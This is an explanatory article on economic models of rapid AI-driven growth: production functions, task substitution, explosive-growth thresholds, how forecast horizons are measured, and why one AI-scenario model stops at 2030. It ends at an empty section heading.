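# Forecast horizons for economic models of rapid AI-driven growth

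## How economists model growth, and what counts as extreme growth

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services an economy produces. Statisticians measure it using gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the planet. Economists use mathematical models to explain past growth and project future growth, and since 2023 a fair number of them have used such models to estimate how artificial intelligence will affect output. Their estimates range from almost no effect to growth ten times faster than today's. Some report results for the next ten years, while others run their simulations past 2100. A model's forecast horizon is how far ahead its results are still informative. This depends on what the model contains, and nearly all of these models share a small set of parts.

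### Inputs, output and TFP

The central part is the production function, a formula that gives the output an economy can produce from its inputs. The simplest version has two inputs. Labor (L) is the work people do. Capital (K) is the durable equipment they do it with: machines, buildings, vehicles, computers. A common form is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output. In a competitive market the exponents equal the shares of income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, and capital's share in rich countries has long stood near a third, as Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note in their guide for non-economists. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek justify this property, constant returns to scale, with a thought experiment: a second earth, with all its workers and all its machines,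 would presumably produce as much as the first.

The remaining letter, A, is total factor productivity (TFP). Nobody observes it directly, so economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of capital and labor from the growth of output. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labor by 1 percent. Capital accounts for a third of 3, or 1 point, and labor for two-thirds of a point, which leaves about 1.3 points for TFP. That remainder includes new technology, better management and measurement error. Many AI forecasts are forecasts of TFP. With the exponents above, an extra point of TFP adds about 1.5 points to GDP in the long run, because higher productivity also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital.

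Capital is an accumulable input, meaning that an economy can invest part of its output in more machines. Investment does not produce more people in the same way. So when technology (A) and labor (L) are fixed, each additional unit of capital adds less output than the last, and with these exponents it takes eight times the capital to double output. In the standard models, lasting growth in output per person therefore has to come from technology.

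### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

Economists use a task-based model for machines that can take over some work but not other work, because treating labor as a single block represents this poorly. In the version in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), output requires many tasks, and either capital or labor can perform each one. Firms pick whichever is cheaper, so a task is automated when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. One of the paper's examples is tilling soil, which people once did by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now do with a GPS-guided tractor.

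How much a better machine raises total output then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers raise the relative quantity of an input when its relative price falls by 1 percent. At zero, buyers use inputs in fixed proportions, as in Trammell and Korinek's examples of left and right shoes, and bicycle frames and wheels. At infinity, buyers take whichever input is cheaper. The dividing line is one. Below it, the scarce input limits output, and an input that becomes abundant earns a shrinking share of spending, as food did once it was plentiful.

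Suppose a restaurant has two equally important tasks, cooking and serving, each at a level of 1, so that output is also 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one-half, output is 1 / (0.5/cooking + 0.5/serving). If a machine multiplies cooking by ten and serving stays the same, output rises to 1.82. With infinite cooking, output would be 2.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10× cooking | Output with 1,000× cooking | Output with infinite cooking |
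|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | no limit |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 500.5 | no limit |

Serving is the weak link here, meaning a slow task that limits output because nothing else can replace it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of the desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

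Jones and Tonetti extend the restaurant arithmetic to the whole economy. If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP and machines become infinitely productive at them, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software adds about 2 percent to output when σ is 0.5. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain is 14 percent when σ is 0.25, 50 percent when it is 0.5 and 238 percent when it is 0.75. At their preferred value of 0.3, the gain is about 19 percent.

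These numbers are too low in one respect, because the calculation holds the output of the other tasks fixed, whereas in practice some displaced workers would move into them. If all the restaurant's cooks switched to waiting tables and doubled the serving, the ceiling at an elasticity of one-half would be 4 instead of 2. The bigger problem is uncertainty about the elasticity itself, because the result for cognitive work varies greatly across values that few economists would rule out. Most estimates for capital and labor as a whole are below one; Jones and Tonetti cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. But all such estimates come from economies in which workers still earned most of the income, and the ceiling exists only as long as at least one essential task cannot be automated.

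### Ideas, researchers and the 2 percent line

Some models take the growth of technology as given. Others try to explain it, and the most widely used explanation in the debate over AI is semi-endogenous growth theory. In this theory, any number of people can use the same idea at once, so one discovery can raise productivity everywhere. But ideas tend to get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers would deliver smaller and smaller percentage improvements, and steady growth needs ever more research. How quickly the difficulty rises, a parameter known as the returns to research, becomes critical once machines do the research. The theory fits the American record. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, observes that the number of researchers grew exponentially over about 80 years while GDP per person grew at only a constant rate.

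Since the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, the theory ties long-run growth to population growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, see support for the theory in the fact that it implies a maximum of roughly 3 percent a year, which is close to the historical record. The theory also implies that as population growth slows this century, growth in output per person should slow too, unless something other than people takes over the research.

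Under the usual assumptions, an economy with these parts settles into balanced growth. Technology makes each worker steadily more productive, and saving is high enough for capital to keep pace. Output and capital grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant, as does the division of income between workers and owners. In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor identified two regularities in industrial economies, a roughly constant growth rate of output per person and a roughly constant labor share of income, and growth theorists have built their models to reproduce them ever since.

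Income per person in the United States has grown steadily, by about 2 percent a year, for 150 years. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet did not visibly change the long-run rate, which is why 2 percent became the default. In the most comprehensive survey of growth experts that Davidson could find, the average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth would average below 5 percent. However, the organizers had shown the experts only twentieth-century data and had not prompted them to think about advanced AI.

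The significance of the 2 percent line is disputed. It may show that even great inventions do not speed up growth, but Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) raises the possibility that the economy needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. Over a longer span, growth has not been constant. According to Davidson, world growth took thousands of years to climb from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and only a few hundred to go from 0.3 to 3 percent. Semi-endogenous models explain this acceleration by the fact that more output led to more people, and so more ideas, until around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) accordingly calls constant exponential growth a recent historical anomaly. The 150-year record is good evidence about technologies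 that leave people doing essential work, but much weaker evidence about one that might not.

### Levels, rates and the 30 percent threshold

Growth rates are easy to misjudge because they compound. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first estimating how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, then calculating the annual growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times as rich as at the start.

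| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2× | 4× |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10× | 100× |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51× | about 2,600× |
| 100% | 1 year | about 33,000× | about 1 billion× |

If growth starts slowly, it must be even faster later to reach the same level of output. For example, if output grows 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must grow almost 25 percent a year for the next ten to reach ten times today's level by year 15.

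Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, about ten times the current rate. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, which requires world output in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes the recovery of a world that loses a third of its output in a catastrophe and then regains it. For comparison, the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century peaked at around 12 percent a year, and they were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

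Explosive growth differs from accelerating growth, in which the rate keeps rising. An economy that grew at a constant 30 percent would be explosive without accelerating. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of AI as a continuation of past automation, growth accelerates for decades but is still far from explosive, reaching only 2.5 percent by 2075.

Published forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects fourteen of them and converts each into the annual growth that AI would add. The lowest, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 points of TFP a year for ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates 0.15 points and Goldman Sachs 1.5. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of about 18 percent a year in a scenario with full automation within 20 years. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, reaches 30 percent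 under its default settings, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect the United States to average that over the next ten years. Double-digit predictions are also common among people at AI companies. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicting 10 to 15 percent and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicting an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. The figures are not strictly comparable, since some refer to TFP and others to GDP, and some to one country and others to the world, but converting them to a common measure would not close the gap of more than four hundredfold between the lowest and the highest.

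Some forecasts disagree even though they use the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with that of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the share of tasks exposed to AI, the share of those worth automating, the cost saving on each and the labor share. Acemoglu's inputs, in that order, are 20, 23, 27 and 53.5 percent, which give 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's are 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent, which give 6.8 percent. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the results differ by a factor of ten because the differences multiply. The three scenarios of a 2026 model from the Anthropic Institute range from 0.12 to 2.10 points a year. The double-digit forecasts come from a different kind of model, in which automation raises output and the extra output funds more automation.

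Debate has not brought the camps closer. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that world growth would exceed 15 percent in any year before 2100. After participants exchanged arguments, the AI experts' median stayed at 25 percent, while the median among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, fell from 5 to 2.5 percent.

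Such differences compound, so they matter more at longer horizons. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30 percent a year while the other grows at 2 percent, the first is 27 percent larger after one year, 11 times larger after ten years, and 128 times larger after 20. Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's forecasts, by contrast, are only about 6 percent apart after a decade. A finance ministry can tolerate either kind of disagreement when drawing up next year's budget. But governments also set pension obligations and tax codes, as AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) points out, and those decisions still apply in later years, when the 30 percent and 2 percent forecasts imply economies of very different sizes.

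## What a forecast horizon is and how it is measured

A pension system that makes promises for 75 years needs growth figures for 75 years, and a model can produce them if it runs for long enough. But the figures for the final decades may contain no information, and the model's assumptions may no longer hold by then. Economists use "horizon" loosely for all of this, so three separate terms are useful.

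The end date, the last year for which a model's authors report results, is a choice. Staff at the Eurosystem, the euro area's network of central banks, have projected the economy up to three years ahead since 2016 (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018, *The trouble with predictions*). The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects productivity and GDP for 75 years because it has to judge whether the Social Security trust fund will stay solvent (Müller and Watson, 2016, *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*).

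The informative horizon is the farthest date at which a forecast still beats a simple benchmark, usually the variable's own long-run average. No one can choose this horizon, but statisticians can estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes.

A model's validity limit is the condition under which its assumptions stop holding, regardless of when that happens. Full automation of work is one such condition for many growth models. A model with an end date of 2100 might have an informative horizon of six months for the growth rate, and it might reach its validity limit in 2040 or never.

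### The error ratio

A forecaster with no model at all can still predict the average. For American output per person, that means forecasting 2 percent growth for next year and equally for 2060. A model is useful for forecasting only if its errors are smaller than those of the average. The usual comparison is between squared errors, which give large misses extra weight:

C(h) = 1 − (expected squared error of the model's forecast h periods ahead) / (expected squared error of the long-run average)

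A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast is no more accurate than the average, and a negative score means it is less accurate. The economist John Galbraith introduced C(h) as "forecast content" in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*. The distance beyond which C(h) is zero or less is the "content horizon", another name for the informative horizon.

The simplest case is a growth rate with an autocorrelation of 0.5, which means that on average half of any deviation from the long-run average remains in the next period. If the long-run average is 2 percent and growth this period is 4 percent, the best forecasts for the next three periods are 3, 2.5 and 2.25 percent. The correlation between growth now and growth h periods later is 0.5^h, and the share of the variance that these forecasts explain is the square of that correlation, 0.25^h.

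| Periods ahead | Forecast | Predictable share of variance | Typical error, relative to quoting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 25% | 87% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6% | 97% |
| 3 | 2.25% | 1.6% | 99% |
| 4 | 2.13% | 0.4% | 99.8% |

The model reduces the typical error by only 13 percent one period ahead, and the gain is negligible after three periods. In theory the gain never reaches zero, so the horizon would be infinite. But the forecaster has to estimate the autocorrelation from limited data, and mistakes in the estimate add to the forecast error. Once that added error exceeds the model's remaining advantage, forecasting the average is more accurate. Researchers can also define the horizon by a minimum score. In this example, the horizon is two periods with a minimum of 5 percent and one period with a minimum of 10 percent.

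The long-run average is a sensible benchmark only for variables that have one. GDP growth arguably does, but the level of GDP keeps rising. Diebold and Kilian (2001), in *Measuring Predictability*, therefore replaced the average with a forecast for a much more distant date. Their measure is one minus the ratio of the expected loss of a forecast j periods ahead to that of a forecast k periods ahead, where k is much larger than j. The measure also allows losses other than squared error. For example, a treasury that minds overestimating its revenue more than underestimating it can use a loss function that penalizes overestimates more heavily.

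The choice of variable and benchmark can completely change how predictable a series appears. In a random walk, each change is independent of the last. Diebold and Kilian's measure, which compares the expected squared error of a forecast j quarters ahead with that of a forecast k quarters ahead, equals 1 − j/k for the level of such a series. With k set at 40, a forecast ten quarters ahead scores 75 percent. A forecast of the changes in the same series would score zero at every distance, because the changes are unpredictable. A claim that a model "can forecast GDP ten years out" therefore means little unless it specifies whether the forecast is of the level or the growth rate, and which benchmark it is judged against.

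Diebold and Kilian applied their measure to American investment spending from 1947 to 1994. Predictability was close to 80 percent one quarter ahead, about 20 percent a year ahead and essentially zero beyond two years. Among the components, investment in structures, such as factories and office buildings, was still more than 20 percent predictable five years ahead, while changes in inventories were virtually unpredictable one year ahead.

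### How far forecasts of GDP growth carry information

Forecast horizons for GDP growth are very short. In *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, Galbraith and Tkacz (2007) fitted models to the first half of a sample of American and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004, then forecast the second half step by step, as if in real time. Some models used only past values of the variable being forecast, and others condensed about 200 economic series into a few common factors. The best models had a horizon of zero to two quarters for quarterly GDP growth, depending on the country and the minimum score. Inflation forecasts made with the same methods remained informative at least 36 months ahead, so not all economic forecasts have such short horizons.

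Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith (2003), in *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, found that models built from many data series improved short-range forecasts of output growth, but found no evidence that they extend the maximum horizon.

Professional forecasters can use news, judgment and conversations with firms as well as statistical models. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested the average growth forecasts of Consensus Economics' survey panels in the G7 countries and the euro area. The forecasts ran from 1996 to 2016 and reached up to six quarters ahead. In one test, they compared the mean squared error of the forecasts with the variance of actual growth. In the other, they checked whether forecasts and outcomes were positively correlated. They applied each test to forecasts one quarter ahead, then two, and so on until it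 no longer found any information. The estimated horizon is the last distance at which the test found information.

For quarterly GDP growth, the median horizon across countries was 1.5 quarters by the first test and 2 by the second. Both tests gave two quarters for the United States, three for the United Kingdom and one each for Japan and Canada, but for Italy the first gave one quarter and the second gave five. Bias may explain such differences, because forecasts that are always too optimistic have large errors but can still rise and fall with actual growth. At longer horizons, forecasters seem to predict the average. In 2016 their longer-range forecasts of American inflation settled at about 2.3 percent, close to the average of 2.27 percent over the whole sample.

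The estimate of two quarters is probably somewhat too pessimistic, because with only 79 quarters of data the tests can easily miss a weak signal. Breitung and Knüppel also ran the tests on artificial data in which the forecasts contained some information at all four distances tested. The most common estimate was a horizon of one period, and the tests found the full horizon in only 1 to 3 percent of the runs. The horizon also depends on how growth is defined. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier work in which it is about four quarters for growth over the previous year, and up to six for the growth of annual GDP. Part of that gain is mechanical, because growth over the four quarters that end two quarters from now includes two quarters that are already over or nearly over.

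Economists still publish forecasts for much later dates. Galbraith and Tkacz reviewed about eighty published forecasting studies and found forecasts of American GDP as far as 40 quarters ahead. The median study went up to eight quarters. They contrast this with weather forecasting, where the public rarely gets daily temperature forecasts for more than seven days ahead, and a meteorologist asked for the temperature on a date next year will quote the historical average for that date. They accept that people may need long economic forecasts anyway, but suggest that forecasters state when a forecast is no better than the historical average.

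### Why long-run projections exist all the same

A pension planner needs to know average growth over the whole planning period, rather than the growth rate in the second quarter of 2071, because average growth determines how large the tax base will be. Booms and recessions partly cancel out in an average, so it is a different forecasting target from the one in the quarterly tests.

Müller and Watson built a method for calculating a range that should contain the average growth rate over the next 10 to 75 years with a stated probability. They took quarterly growth of American GDP per person from 1947 to 2014 and reduced it to its mean and twelve weighted averages, which capture slow swings lasting about eleven years or more. They discarded the faster movements, which are a poor guide to the long run. Weighted averages over many quarters are approximately normally distributed, which gives a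 formula for the range. The main unknown is how persistent the slow swings are. Less than seventy years of data contains few long swings, so the method averages over many possible degrees of persistence.

| Average growth over the next | 67% range, 1947–2014 data | 90% range, 1947–2014 data | 90% range, 1901–2014 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 to 3.0% | 0.3 to 3.7% | −1.4 to 6.2% |
| 25 years | 1.3 to 2.6% | 0.7 to 3.0% | −0.1 to 4.3% |
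| 50 years | 1.5 to 2.4% | 0.8 to 2.8% | 0.4 to 3.6% |
| 75 years | 1.5 to 2.4% | 0.9 to 2.7% | 0.7 to 3.3% |

The ranges for average growth narrow over longer horizons because good and bad years have more time to cancel out, but the range for the level of output widens. After 75 years, the 90 percent range from the postwar data runs from about 2 to about 7.5 times the starting level. Müller and Watson also calculated a more cautious version, which has to keep its stated accuracy however persistent the swings in growth are. Its 90 percent range for 75 years is much wider, from −0.9 to 3.2 percent.

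The middle of each range is close to the historical average, so by the error-ratio definition these projections add nothing to the benchmark. But they do estimate how wrong the benchmark might be. A planner can use that estimate to check whether the trust fund would survive 75 years of 0.9 percent growth. This is what Müller and Watson mean when they conclude that informative probability statements about the very long run are still possible.

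Forecast ranges for average growth over 50 years are hard to check, because even a century of data contains few separate 50-year periods. Müller and Watson tested a simpler version of their method using only data from 1901 to 1946. It gave a 67 percent range of 0.1 to 3.7 percent for average growth from 1947 to 1992. Actual growth was 2.1 percent, which is inside the range, but the range was very wide because the volatile years before 1947 included the Depression and two world wars. If the forecaster had known how calm the postwar economy would be, the range would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent.

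*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* extends the check to many countries and to horizons of up to 50 years. For several of the models tested, ranges meant to contain actual GDP growth 68 percent of the time did so about that often in the median country. In individual countries, the rate was often much higher or lower. NBER's summary of this research, *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, reports that the best-performing models project GDP growth of 1.5 percent, with a 68 percent range of 0.7 to 2.3 percent.

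The best-known figures for the world as a whole come from Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018). *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* compares the expert survey that Davidson cites with a statistical approach based on slow movements in past growth. The experts gave percentiles for average annual growth instead of a single best guess, which showed how uncertain they were. The main result for 2010 to 2100 is again a median of 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Over 90 years, growth of 2.1 percent makes people about 6.5 times as rich. Growth one standard deviation lower makes them 2.4 times as rich, and growth one standard deviation higher makes them 17 times as rich. Christensen and colleagues note that this is considerably more uncertainty than existing forecasts implied, and that it makes extreme climate change more likely than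 policymakers had assumed.

Climate policy needs even longer projections, because carbon dioxide emitted today will do damage for centuries. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses projections of population, output and emissions that run for about 300 years, long enough to capture the vast majority of the damage after discounting. An appendix to *The Social Cost of Carbon* describes growth distributions for 100 to 300 years ahead whose tails were so wide that the researchers censored the extremes. The 300-year horizon was chosen because of the physics of carbon dioxide and the discount rate, so it is not evidence that anyone can foresee growth that far ahead.

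### Forecasting growth and forecasting the effect of a policy

A model can fail every test of this kind and still be useful. For example, a government could use the growth model with capital and labor exponents of one-third and two-thirds to estimate the effect of raising investment from 20 to 24 percent of output. Long-run output would be about 9.5 percent higher, because with these exponents it rises with the square root of the investment share, and the square root of 1.2 is 1.095.

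The same model is useless for predicting next year's growth. If the capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, the extra investment enlarges it by 1.6 percent in the first year, which raises output by about half a percent. Annual growth of American GDP per person has had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points since 1947, so an ordinary recession or boom would hide the effect. But the government is comparing the future with and without the policy, and a recession that occurs in both cases has little effect on the difference between them.

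A forecast horizon can lengthen when forecasters know about an event in advance, as Breitung and Knüppel's data show. Several governments in their sample announced large changes in value-added tax well ahead of time, and shoppers tend to buy more before a tax rise and less afterwards. Breitung and Knüppel left the affected periods out of their main results for Japan and the United Kingdom. When they included them, the horizon for Japanese inflation rose from three or four quarters to at least six, the longest they tested. The horizon for Japanese consumer spending also rose to at least six quarters, whereas without those periods the forecasts had been informative only about the current quarter, and by one test not even about that. Forecasters knew when the tax would change and the direction of its effect, though they were no better at foreseeing shocks in general.

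Conditional forecasts, which predict what happens if a stated condition comes true, can have longer horizons than unconditional ones, but they are harder to test. The condition either comes true or it doesn't, so nobody can compare both outcomes to observe the error in a predicted effect or calculate the error ratio. Economists have to rely on indirect evidence, such as comparisons between countries that did and did not adopt a policy, or whether the model's simulated economy behaves like a real one.

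The second kind of check can mislead. Diebold and Kilian applied it to a well-known 1985 model by Gary Hansen, in which random changes in technology drive booms and recessions, by comparing the predictability of each simulated series with that of its counterpart in American data. When they used a common filter to remove slow movements, almost every series matched. But that filter gives nearly any series the same pattern of predictability, so the match proved little. When they removed a linear trend instead, output, investment, consumption and capital still matched, but hours worked were harder to predict in the model than in the data, and productivity was easier. Someone who checked only output would have missed the model's error on hours worked.

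### The assumption that the future resembles the past

All these measures assume that the process that produced past growth will also produce future growth. Breitung and Knüppel's tests assume that growth is stationary, meaning that its average, its variance and the way it depends on earlier values do not change over time. Galbraith and Tkacz make the same assumption and warn that if the average shifted partway through the sample, deviations from the overall average will look more persistent than they were, and the estimated horizon will be too long.

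The average does shift. The IMF (2019) tracked the long-term forecasts that Consensus Economics collects for 38 economies, which together produce roughly 90 percent of world output. In 2010 forecasters expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent in 2020. By 2018 they had cut their long-term forecast to 2.5 percent. That revision followed a financial crisis, a kind of event with many precedents.

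Müller and Watson's method is less restrictive because it allows average growth to drift. They tested it on artificial data with sudden breaks in level and volatility, modeled on those in the postwar American economy. The cautious version of their 90 percent range contained the outcome 79 to 95 percent of the time, so it handles breaks of that size reasonably well. They also acknowledge that a large enough break after the sample ends can make any method fail.

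Explosive growth would be such a break. Average growth of 30 percent a year would lie about 25 standard deviations above Christensen and colleagues' median, which has a probability of effectively zero under a normal distribution. But the historical record contains no advanced AI and the survey included no question about it, so this figure is not evidence against explosive growth.

The error ratio also becomes a poor measure of accuracy after a large break in growth. Suppose a forecaster predicts 10 percent growth, the benchmark is still the old average of 2 percent, and growth turns out to be 20 percent. The squared error is 100 for the forecast and 324 for the benchmark, so the forecast's squared error is 69 percent lower than the benchmark's. That is a far larger improvement than any quarterly GDP forecast in the literature achieves, even though the forecast missed by ten percentage points.

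## Where models of AI and the economy stop, and the reasons given

Economists who model the effects of AI cannot use past data to work out how long their results will stay informative, because AI might change the process that produced those data. They need other reasons for choosing an end date. A model may leave out something that will matter after a certain year, its inputs may rest on data with little bearing on later decades, or a government may need figures for a particular period.

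*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, models the American economy only to the start of 2030 and explains unusually clearly why it stops there. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the paper in September 2026.

### Five assumptions about AI

The model is task-based, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, and has two groups of workers. AI can take over or help with the tasks of the 62 percent of American workers in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. It has no direct effect on the tasks of the other 38 percent, such as electricians and cooks.

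A scenario depends mainly on five numbers, which contract review can illustrate. The first is how many tasks AI affects, and contract review counts as one if AI can do it. Diffusion is the share of contracts that firms actually review with AI. The gain per use is how much cheaper each of those reviews becomes. The share automated is the fraction of those reviews that AI does without a lawyer. The last number is how many new tasks, such as checking the AI's work, people get for each task that AI takes over.

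| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected, as a share of all work people are paid for | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use, in logarithms | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share automated | same as 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | same as 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

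A gain of 0.45 in logarithms means productivity on the task rises by 57 percent, and a gain of 0.80 means it more than doubles.

The starting values for the first two inputs come from rough data. The 14 percent is based on how much people use Claude for the tasks in each occupation. Use that only assists a worker counts as half. For diffusion, Korinek and colleagues began with a Census Bureau survey in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. They lowered the figure to 10 percent because those firms use it for only a few of their tasks. The starting gains reflect field trials and the experience of leading firms. They are only about a quarter of the 1.6 (a fivefold rise in productivity) that other researchers estimated from conversations with Claude. All the values for 2030 are assumptions.

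Multiplying the first three inputs by labor's share of income, 60 percent, gives the approximate gain in TFP. For the substantial scenario at the start of 2030, the calculation is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. AI performs 12 percent of the economy's work in this example (0.30 × 0.40), and the exact solution of the model is slightly lower, at 0.029.

This formula leaves out the share of tasks automated and the number of new tasks because they have almost no effect on TFP. They do affect how the gain is divided and how much capital the economy needs. When a firm automates a task, everything it used to pay workers for that task goes to the owners of machines and software instead, even if the saving is tiny. Firms then want more capital, and the additional capital raises output further, which is why GDP rises much more than TFP in the results.

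| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

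In the modest scenario, AI gives the economy about ten extra months of ordinary growth, spread over four years. Growth in the substantial scenario is faster than the dot-com peak of 4.7 percent in 1999. The extreme scenario gets only halfway to the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, but no event in American history comes close to matching the scenario's size and speed.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about the five model inputs that ordinary people can judge, such as what AI will be able to do by 2030 and how long a displaced worker will need to find a new job. They then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, and the middle half of the results ran from 3 to 19 percent. This range reflects how much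 respondents' opinions differ, so it is a poor guide to how likely each outcome is.

### Most of the difference appears in the last two years

All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 values for tasks affected and diffusion. Both then follow S-shaped curves, while the gain per use stays flat or rises linearly. Putting these inputs into the approximate TFP formula gives each scenario's path.

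| Start of year | TFP gain, modest | TFP gain, substantial | TFP gain, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2028 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 2029 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| 2030 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |

The gap between the modest and extreme scenarios grows from 2.3 points at the start of 2028 to almost 14 points two years later. More than four-fifths of the final gap comes from 2028 and 2029, the two years farthest from the data. A reader who trusted the model only until the end of 2027 would learn little about which policies to prepare, because the modest and substantial scenarios call for nearly the same policies until then.

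MIT Stone Center spreads the extreme scenario's total gain evenly over the six years from 2024, which gives 2.10 points of extra TFP growth a year. This average hides how uneven the gain is, because in the model AI adds about three times that much in the final year.

Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities improve and how quickly businesses adopt them. GDP statistics may take longer to show which of the model's scenarios is occurring. By the model's approximate equations, AI adds only about one percentage point more to growth in 2027 in the substantial scenario than in the modest one, a difference small enough for an ordinary recession to hide. Axios also reports the concern that other shocks could obscure the early signals.

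The scenarios might be distinguishable sooner by their inputs. On the paper's curves, diffusion at the start of 2028 is 14 percent in the modest scenario, 19 percent in the substantial one and 25 percent in the extreme one. Surveys could detect these differences, but only if they measured how often people use AI for each task. The Census survey counts firms that use AI, and Korinek and colleagues had to guess how to convert 18 percent of firms into 10 percent of uses.

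### Why the model stops at 2030

The model covers only AI's effects on cognitive tasks and does not account for rapid advances in robotics. "Largely for this reason, we do not extend the analysis beyond 2030," Korinek and colleagues write. The end date is thus an estimate of when machines might start to take over physical work quickly, at which point the model would no longer be valid. The model would fail before 2030 if capable robots spread in 2028. If they took until 2045, its treatment of manual work would hold up for longer, though some of its other assumptions would not.

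If the extreme scenario's S-shaped curves continue past its end and the gain per use keeps rising at the same pace, the paper's more exact TFP formula gives a burst of growth that soon fades. AI adds about 6 points to TFP growth in 2029 and 7 points in 2030, but less than 3 points in 2035, because by then it is doing about 98 percent of cognitive work and has almost none left to take over. Even if cognitive work became free, TFP would never exceed about 2.6 times its no-AI level. Running the model to 2040 would misleadingly show growth returning to normal after a boom, a result that occurs only because the model leaves out robots.

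The extreme scenario also makes its own assumption that robots cannot replace manual workers less plausible. Wages outside the cognitive occupations end up 34 percent above their no-AI path, because manual workers become scarce relative to everything else. At those wages, a robot that was slightly too expensive to replace an electrician in 2026 might be worth buying.

### Simplifications that matter more over longer periods

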